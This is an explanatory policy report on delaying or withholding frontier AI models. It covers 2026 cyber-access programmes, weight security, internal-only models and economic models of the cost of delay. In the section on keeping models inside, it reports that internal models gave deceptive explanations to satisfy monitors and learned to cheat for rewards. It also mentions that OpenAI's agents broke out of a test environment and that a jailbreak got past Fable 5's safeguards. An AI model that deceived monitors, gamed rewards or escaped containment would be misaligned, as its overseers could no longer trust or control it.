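Published lags are usually measured from a closed model's public release. The developer knows about the capability earlier, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores in private before any release. OpenAI announced its first warning about Astra 27 days before releasing the model. If an open-weight equivalent arrives six to seven months after the release, the window is 27 days longer when measured from the warning. A two-week pause would then use 6 to 7% of that longer window, and a six-week pause 18 to 20%.

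This calculation assumes that rivals need the public model to catch up, as they do for distillation. If they are developing the capability independently, their progress doesn't depend on the release date. Suppose a rival will reach the capability seven months after the leader detects it. Outsiders will measure a six-month lag if the leader releases its model after one month, but only a three-month lag if it releases after four, although the rival is no faster. A shrinking published lag may therefore mean that leading developers are keeping their models private for longer.

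Anthropic began withholding Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April 2026, which provides a partial test of how much such a measure delays others. Within about five months, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as similarly strong at building exploits. Chinese developers could not freely query Mythos Preview during that time, but they could use other strong models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The hold gave defenders a head start of some months, but there is no way to tell how much shorter it would have been with a public release.

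A developer deciding how long it can pause should count from the day it first detects the capability, because thieves can steal the weights from then on and rivals may already be close. Everyone else can start preparing only when they hear about it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses "in recent months" and told the US government promptly, but didn't make their public statement until 5 December. They plan to finish replacing the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Another organisation that began in December and needed as long would finish later, and the weaknesses might no longer be secret by then.

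### Slowing down to protect the weights

Theft can erase a long lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so if they race to build much more capable models, China could steal them almost immediately. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a state.

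Pausing while improving security could therefore lengthen a developer's usable lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead, but spies would steal its next model one month after training, so its usable lead is only one month. If it first spends six weeks securing its systems, rivals gain six weeks but have to build the model themselves. The usable lead becomes four and a half months.

The example assumes that six weeks of work would stop the spies. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer to contain its own agents, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is a different and probably longer job. Spies may also steal training methods, or recruit an employee who knows them, which would help a rival even if the weights were safe. A company can also improve its security without pausing, so a pause helps only if the next model would otherwise be finished before the protections are, or if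 both need the same engineers.

Suppose a company has a six-month lead, but spies would steal its model after one month. Pausing to improve security is then worthwhile only if the work succeeds in less than five months, which would leave the company more than one month ahead. If the work takes a year, rivals that keep their usual pace will be six months ahead when the company resumes.

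## Who is left without access when a capability is held back?

A release hold gives defenders months to prepare, but some benefit more than others. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft could use Claude Mythos Preview to search its own code, while most hospitals had the same months but no access to the model. Pauses and staged access also favour some people over others, in different ways.

### Who keeps the capability

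A development pause denies a new capability to everyone it binds, including the developer, but it leaves existing models in place. If every frontier company stopped training, the company with the best unreleased model would keep its advantage over the others, and over the public, until training resumed. A pause that binds only one company or country shifts the advantage to those who keep developing, who may be less careful. IFP therefore recommends that governments avoid measures that systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.

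When a developer holds back a release, it keeps access to the capability and outsiders go without. The same happens when companies keep models private for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but that the company has no plans to release. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the earlier one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

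That gap was probably modest, but it could grow if AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors. A company could then improve its private models much faster than its public ones. IFP warns that this could concentrate economic power in the company or give it a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion, and it calls these risks speculative but plausible.

Staged access gives the capability to a larger group, which someone has to choose. Most of the disputes of 2026 were about who chose the group and how.

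### Who received Claude Mythos

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named 11 partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

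This first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from those industries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

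This criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving access to few recipients. When a large software vendor fixes a flaw, it can protect thousands of hospitals at once. But a single hospital will almost never qualify, and the vendor won't look for mistakes in the hospital's own settings or in software that its staff wrote years ago. The hospital also has to install the vendor's patch before it benefits.

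The June expansion took Mythos beyond the US and UK, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. That partial list includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and access in little more than 15 countries leaves out most of the world. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) notes that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access too.

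Anthropic declined to name the 150 groups it added, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names may protect these groups from attackers looking for the model, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic applied its criterion consistently or favoured large customers.

The programme still had only about 200 members, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

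### When Washington chose the customers

Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos 5, has safeguards that block much cyber work. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5.

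Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge the disagreement. Fortune (2026) reports that officials lifted the restrictions in late June, after Anthropic created more safeguards.

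In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. A French utility that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a decision that neither it nor the French government could contest.

Officials had a more direct role in OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI agreed to offer it first to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would decide "on a customer by customer basis" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI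 released the model publicly on 9 July.

Both restrictions ended within weeks, but they worried businesses that needed to plan. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, a startup founder, added that laboratories might game any benchmarks such rules relied on.

### What approved defenders can use

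By autumn, both companies had replaced hand-picked lists with programmes that defenders could apply to join. OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue and Red tiers in August. Anthropic introduced three tiers on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Paid plans only |
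| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Standard safeguards remain on Astra |
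| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Joining Blue made little difference for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests such as developing exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red members. Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused most of the requests. The test did not cover routine defensive work, where Blue may help much more.

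Blue members also waited for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI said Blue members would get the model's advanced cyber abilities after the first small group of testers. By November, they could still use Astra only with its standard safeguards, according to OpenAI's current rules, although the company was working on extending access. Individuals cannot apply for Red. A skilled independent researcher therefore had weaker tools than a company employee doing the same job.

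The rest of the public had even less access. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI excluded people on its free and cheapest paid plans when the rollout began. These users went without Astra's general abilities, not just its cyber skills.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now gives individuals access to Mythos-class models for defensive work, and aims to answer their applications within two days. The Red Team tier is harder to enter because applicants need background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent published finding must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. These requirements exclude some competent newcomers along with some impostors.

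For many small defenders, this wider access came late. Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to general applications six months after launching Glasswing. According to Anthropic's own researchers, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was by then similar to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Small defenders had benefited from patches that others made, but had little or no head start with the model itself.

### The case for wider access, and the reply

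Altman objects to restriction mainly because it concentrates power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes a choice between power held by a small group and power spread widely. In a plan quoted by ThePrint, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the future is safer if "power is broadly distributed", so that more of the world can help build resilience. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that by August he was warning that a handful of companies or people might control AI.

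OpenAI does not fully follow this principle, since it reserves GPT-6 Cyber for approved organisations. Altman's argument is a better case for keeping restrictions brief and accountable than for having none.

The usual argument for limiting access is that open access also helps attackers. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that, without suitable safeguards, Astra's abilities "could also make attackers more effective", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

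Attackers and defenders would not benefit equally from access to the same powerful bug-finding model. An attacker needs one usable flaw, while a hospital has to find and patch many without interrupting care. A hospital with two technicians and a long list of overdue updates would probably be worse off after a public release, even though it could use the model too, because it needs staff and finished patches more than help finding bugs.

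It is harder to justify excluding people who could use the model immediately, such as independent researchers and small security firms. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models by August. Others are harmed too, because flaws these defenders would have found remain in software that hospitals use.

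Developers have a reason to admit even these people gradually, since every new organisation might have a dishonest employee or a stolen account. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model. With *n* organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. That is about 5% for 50 organisations (roughly the size of Glasswing at its launch), 18% for 200 (Glasswing after June) and 86% for 2,000 (Daybreak by September).

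Such a leak is less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can monitor the account and shut it down. Hardware security keys and close monitoring can also lower the risk per member, which allows a much larger membership at the same overall risk. A developer that wants to widen access quickly therefore has to invest in vetting and monitoring before it finishes the model.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

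In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to withhold future models from the public and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The account comes from an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, which is enough to establish that the debate was serious but not how many employees took each side.

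They worried mainly about control. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a reward, and the most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. One researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company said it might slow or hold back releases even when this was costly, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

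An internal-only policy would also let a few companies decide which problems their best models work on. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. Anyone can read a published proof, so some of the model's benefits can reach people outside the company. But a hospital or a foreign university cannot ask the model its own questions.

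Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety when releasing models. The same distrust is a reason not to give those executives exclusive use of the most powerful models.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes an option in which companies could instead offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would share more of the benefits than internal use alone. But researchers warned that even internal testing and use carried risks. Restricting the applications would do little to reduce those risks.

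### Monopoly, capture and the view from China

A slowdown can look like an attempt by the leaders to protect their position. In September, Dario Amodei proposed a plan that would begin by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Laboratories in the US and other democracies would then coordinate, followed by some form of international coordination that includes China.

Chinese reactions were hostile. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which accused the US of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance.

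This suspicion has some basis. IFP's programme for managing automated AI research combines preparations for pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to extend the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants China to accept limits while it is behind. But the US would lose some of its lead if it slowed down and China did not, so a slowdown would be a poor way to seek dominance. President Trump rejected the idea for a similar reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". IFP also recommends that the US and China develop risk guidelines together, which they could start doing before either agreed to slow down.

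Critics inside the US make a similar charge against the companies, accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance through requirements that only large companies can afford. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. A rule that froze everyone's progress would preserve their lead, and costly testing requirements could reinforce it.

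A company's commercial interest does not show that its warning is false, and Alberto himself regards Amodei as mostly honest. The content of a rule is better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. A rule that applies only to the most capable models, whoever makes them, mainly burdens the leading companies. Requirements for every developer, or an approval process run with their help, would be more suspect. One of IFP's criteria opposes new regulatory machinery that could concentrate power within a small set of companies.

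### Remedies for unequal access

Developers could publish a timetable for widening access. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would widen access to Mythos over the coming weeks, but it gave no date. OpenAI also gave no date for bringing Astra's advanced abilities to Blue. With a timetable, a water company could arrange staff and maintenance in advance. The dates should reflect how soon attackers are likely to get an equivalent model. If that will take six or seven months, defenders who wait six months have almost no head start. A developer might still need to postpone an expansion because its safeguards were not ready, but it could publicly explain why.

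Defenders can also receive a model's results without using the model directly. In August, Anthropic began running its code-scanning service on Mythos 5 for business customers. The service finds flaws in a customer's own code and suggests patches for a person to review, but the customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. Indirect access makes it less dangerous to include many small organisations, so it is the most promising way to achieve wide coverage. Researchers who need to explore unusual attacks would still need direct access.

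For now, the developer mostly decides who gets that direct access. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to do such work. That body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for countries and sectors that commercial programmes overlook. But independence from the developer is not enough. When the US government approved GPT-5.6's customers, it took the choice away from OpenAI without giving applicants clearer rules. A body under one government would also leave other states dependent on it, so international membership matters.

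Subsidies matter more than formal eligibility for defenders without money or specialist staff. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which the company hoped defenders would use within six months. The programme gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It began in the US and was to expand to partner countries later. A pilot with an American information-sharing organisation, whose members include public hospitals, combines access with training and practical help.

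Anthropic has a smaller programme, worth up to $15 million, for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. California and Texas had joined by the time it launched, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

OpenAI's $1 billion scheme will probably help a struggling utility less than the figure suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. Credit can pay for a search of old code, but not for a replacement control system or an engineer to install it overnight. It may also leave the utility reliant on OpenAI once the subsidy ends. Public money for technicians and equipment would avoid both problems and help organisations in countries the companies have not yet reached.

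None of these programmes prevents a developer from using a private model to extend its own lead. The AI Futures Project addresses this by proposing that companies wait before using a new model for AI research. A company could still withhold a dangerous model from the public, but for some months it also couldn't use the model to help build the next one. It would have less to gain from secrecy, and outsiders would have more reason to believe that it was holding the model back for safety.

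## What does delay cost?

Even when a pause achieves its purpose, the developer loses revenue and some of its lead, and everyone else waits longer for the benefits of the next model. These losses are modest if the pause lasts two weeks, but a pause of several years could lead to a great many deaths that would otherwise have been prevented, provided that advanced AI helps medicine as much as its developers expect.

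### Who pays, and how

During a training pause, users keep the models they already have and only wait longer for better ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under a safety policy that may delay development by up to a year.

A pause may make patients wait longer for treatments that AI would help develop. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. A day's delay could cause at most that many deaths, and the real number would be lower because no AI would prevent every death. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a day's delay would result in 1,700 deaths and a year's delay in about 620,000. Because new treatments need trials and factories, these deaths would come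 long after the pause, and nobody could trace them back to it.

The developer loses sales and competitive position. OpenAI also now spends extra computing power on monitoring, but that is due to the safeguards, not the delay. Society loses much less than the company. A customer who switches to a rival still gets a model, and a company that stops only its training can keep selling its existing models. The developer's loss of position matters to other people mainly if the rival that moves ahead is less careful.

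Progress may also be faster after a pause than before it, because chips and research ideas accumulate in the meantime. People would then have less time to adapt to each new model.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His model counts only the interests of people alive today and measures them mainly in expected years of life.

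He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If a successful launch left people with 60 years to live instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

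People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the annual rate at which safety research shrinks that chance. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the risk after a successful one (1 in 1,400). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

*rp* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

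The left side is how much another year of research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the chance of dying during that year, counted only in cases where the launch would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the time people live while they wait.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another month of research removes 0.175 percentage points of risk, while the delay does as much harm as adding 0.161 points, so it is better to wait. Each month of research removes less as the risk falls, and after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%, waiting is no longer worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5%, a month of research removes only 0.044 points and the delay does as much harm as adding 0.192, so under Bostrom's condition it is better to launch immediately.

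The table gives the best waiting times for a range of assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting is pointless when research is very slow, a wait of nearly a decade is justified when research is moderately fast, and fast research removes most of the risk in four years.

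Bostrom then allows the speed of research to change, assuming a burst of safety progress once the system is finished because researchers can probably learn more from it than from its predecessors. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause at completion is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause before using it widely.

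This favours holding a model back from release over halting training early, provided the model can be kept safely during the hold. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment before any release, which is a good reason to doubt that developers could safely take their time studying a far more capable system. If they couldn't contain such a system, developers would need to pause before building it.

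Bostrom also models safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. The best plan is then a rule that uses the test results to decide when to launch, instead of a date fixed in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly. A good evaluation can therefore reduce the harm from delay by showing when more waiting is unnecessary.

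### Whose interests, and how much progress?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. This is the most serious omission, because including them can greatly change how long it is best to wait. Suppose the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting, because they don't threaten the species. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 29 years.

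Waiting still has a downside on this view, because superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI is a large part of it, but tends to increase it if most of the risk comes from other technologies, such as synthetic biology. Carlsmith accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today and for humanity's wider safety, but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would still show a good deal of restraint.

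In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the paper's reasoning, which counts only existing people, would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse that approach, all things considered, and regards it as one part of a fuller moral view. Another commenter defended it, arguing that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. That is probably true, but people who care less about future generations can still care whether there are any.

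In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom also objects on behalf of people alive today. He doubts that most of them would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom tries to allow for caution by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life, but this lengthens the best waits only moderately and does not address consent. People's interests also conflict, since an old or seriously ill person has more to lose from waiting than a healthy 20-year-old.

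The rate of safety progress, *r*, is another weak point. Gan notes that researchers have no estimate of how much a month of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Also, in Bostrom's simplest model, safety improves over time whatever people do. But if nobody uses a pause for safety work, *r* is zero, and waiting makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is above 97%.

The size of the benefit matters just as much. By Bostrom's formula, if a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the eight-month wait in the earlier example would become nearly 11 years. Discounting future years can also lengthen the wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the optimal choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on very large and very long-lasting benefits, and people who expect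 less from AI should be more willing to wait.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk people should accept to become richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. With γ at 1, Jones finds it best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, Jones finds it best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

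If the risk is 2% a year, it is best not to start in either case. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. A 2% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% that a year of AI-driven growth adds.

Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even unlimited wealth raises that limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does, and people can weigh it directly against the risk of dying.

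The loss from delay therefore depends mainly on what the delayed AI would do. Postponing a cure is a large loss, but people who are already rich lose little by waiting to consume more. Poorer people lose more from slower growth, and Jones notes that they would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards.

Jones mostly compares using AI with not using it, and leaves aside the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include pauses. A 2025 correction fixed an error in the code and showed that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and they should accept less risk than the model allows.

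### What the freed resources do

A pause frees chips and staff, and what is lost depends on how they are used instead. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer resources either to safety and resilience work or to wider use of AI, including specialised applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and that overall innovation need not slow down.

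Customers could even benefit from a short pause. Gan's scenario starts with a developer that uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the developer moved the capability research share to customers, they would have just over twice as much computing power. Gan assumes that the value of a service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so customers would get about 45% more value at first. That gain is immediate, while the loss from not having better models grows as the pause goes on.

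The example probably makes the proposal look better than it is. Chips can switch from training to serving customers fairly easily, but an expert in training methods may be of little use to a hospital trying to adopt AI. Some work also needs a better model, however cheap the old one becomes. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol might never have matched what GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux, even if it had been run more often.

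The two uses of computing power that IFP recommends also conflict. Using it to serve customers keeps the cost of a pause down but does little to reduce the danger that prompted the pause. Using it for safety research does the reverse. A company left to itself may choose neither. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the computing power to training other models. A rule that covers only one model is therefore unlikely to produce the shift that IFP wants.

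The AI Futures Project gives another reason to keep using existing models during a slowdown. If developers advance only when it is safe, they have more time to use capable AI for safety research and improving institutions. A ban on new data centres would waste this opportunity. IFP warns that governments might impose such a ban if they were unprepared for a crisis, and that it would hold back useful applications as well as risky research.

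### Would progress jump after a pause?

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Researchers may also have found better methods in the meantime. Such a stockpile is usually called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because AI might then advance explosively and people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a related argument that faster progress now might make later progress smoother or slower.

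Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of the jump. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The estimate supposes that the developer halts capability research at the start of this period and later resumes with the same share of its computing power.

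| Length of pause | Delay in reaching the final level | Time from restart to final level |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 6 weeks | 15 days | 17 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 11 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays the final level by only five months, because 18 months of progress happens in the 11 months after the pause. After a six-week pause, the speed-up is barely noticeable. New methods discovered during a pause would make the speed-up larger, but a long pause might also make it smaller by discouraging companies from buying chips.

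No frontier developer has stopped for long enough to test the theory, so there is little direct evidence either way. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This implies that even more of the lost time would be recovered, but Anthropic held back only one training run.

In the table's example, catching up never puts the developer ahead of where it would have been without the pause. Each capability level still arrives later, so people have more time in total to prepare, though less time between levels. That trade suits defences people can build in advance, such as stocks of protective equipment. It is worse for software maintainers, who may not know which flaws to fix until a new model finds them.

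A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting the pace after the restart. Gan shows that a developer that starts a year late could follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, because it would have four times as much in total. The rest could go to safety research or customers. A company with close rivals probably wouldn't do this voluntarily. IFP's proposal would need a similar limit, since chips that serve customers during a pause can go back to training when it ends.

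### A few weeks or a few years

OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were short, so the companies mainly lost money and competitive position. Customers kept their existing models, and other companies went on building new ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably postpones useful ones by about as long, because much the same research produces both. At 1,700 lives per day of delay, the loss would be 3,400 to 5,100 lives. That loss would be serious, but the estimate is speculative, and even a small improvement in safety could outweigh it.

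If every frontier company halted for three years, nobody else could supply the missing models, and existing ones would have fewer new uses left to find. If the halt delayed medical benefits by the full three years, about 1.9 million more people would die on the same assumption, or ten times as many if AI would prevent one death in ten. A catch-up jump would reduce these losses, but it would also bring back some of the danger that the halt was meant to avoid.

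A long halt may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom warns that each time the date for resuming arrives, postponing it again may look sensible, especially if the people in charge are neither old nor ill. Competition limits the delay when a leading company pauses alone, because the company has a strong reason to resume once a rival catches up, but it would not limit the delay under a well-enforced international ban.

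## How can the gains and costs be weighed together?

A pause is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes. Written as a rule, a developer should pause if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C* + *R*

Here Δ*p* is how much the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, *C* is the cost of delay, and *R* is the extra harm expected from rivals that don't pause. The rule puts the legal idea of balance in numerical form.

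### The break-even rule at work

Suppose a model could help attackers cause $1 trillion of damage, and a six-week pause for repairs would lower the chance of such an attack by 0.5 percentage points. The pause would prevent $5 billion of expected damage. Suppose also that the delay would cost $2 billion, and that a less careful rival would gain enough ground to raise the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, adding $1 billion of expected damage. The pause would then cost $3 billion in total, leaving an expected net gain of $2 billion.

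The table shows how that net gain changes when one input is half or twice as large.

| Input | Starting value | Net gain if halved | Net gain if doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 0.5 points | −$0.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Loss from a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $0 | $6 billion |
| Cost of delay | $2 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| Probability added by rivals | 0.1 points | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |

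The result depends most on how much the pause reduces the probability of catastrophe, and halving that reduction is the only change in the table that makes the pause harmful. The size of the loss matters slightly less because a worse catastrophe also makes the rival's progress more harmful. If rivals add as much risk as the pause removes, the pause fails the test no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

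People disagree about the loss by far more than a factor of two, though. If the loss is $100 billion, the same pause has a net cost of $1.6 billion, and if it is $10 trillion, the pause has a net gain of $38 billion. There is no agreed figure for human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a risk of extinction that grows with the economy and examines how much of that risk a benevolent planner would accept. As in Jones's model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls. If it falls quickly, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

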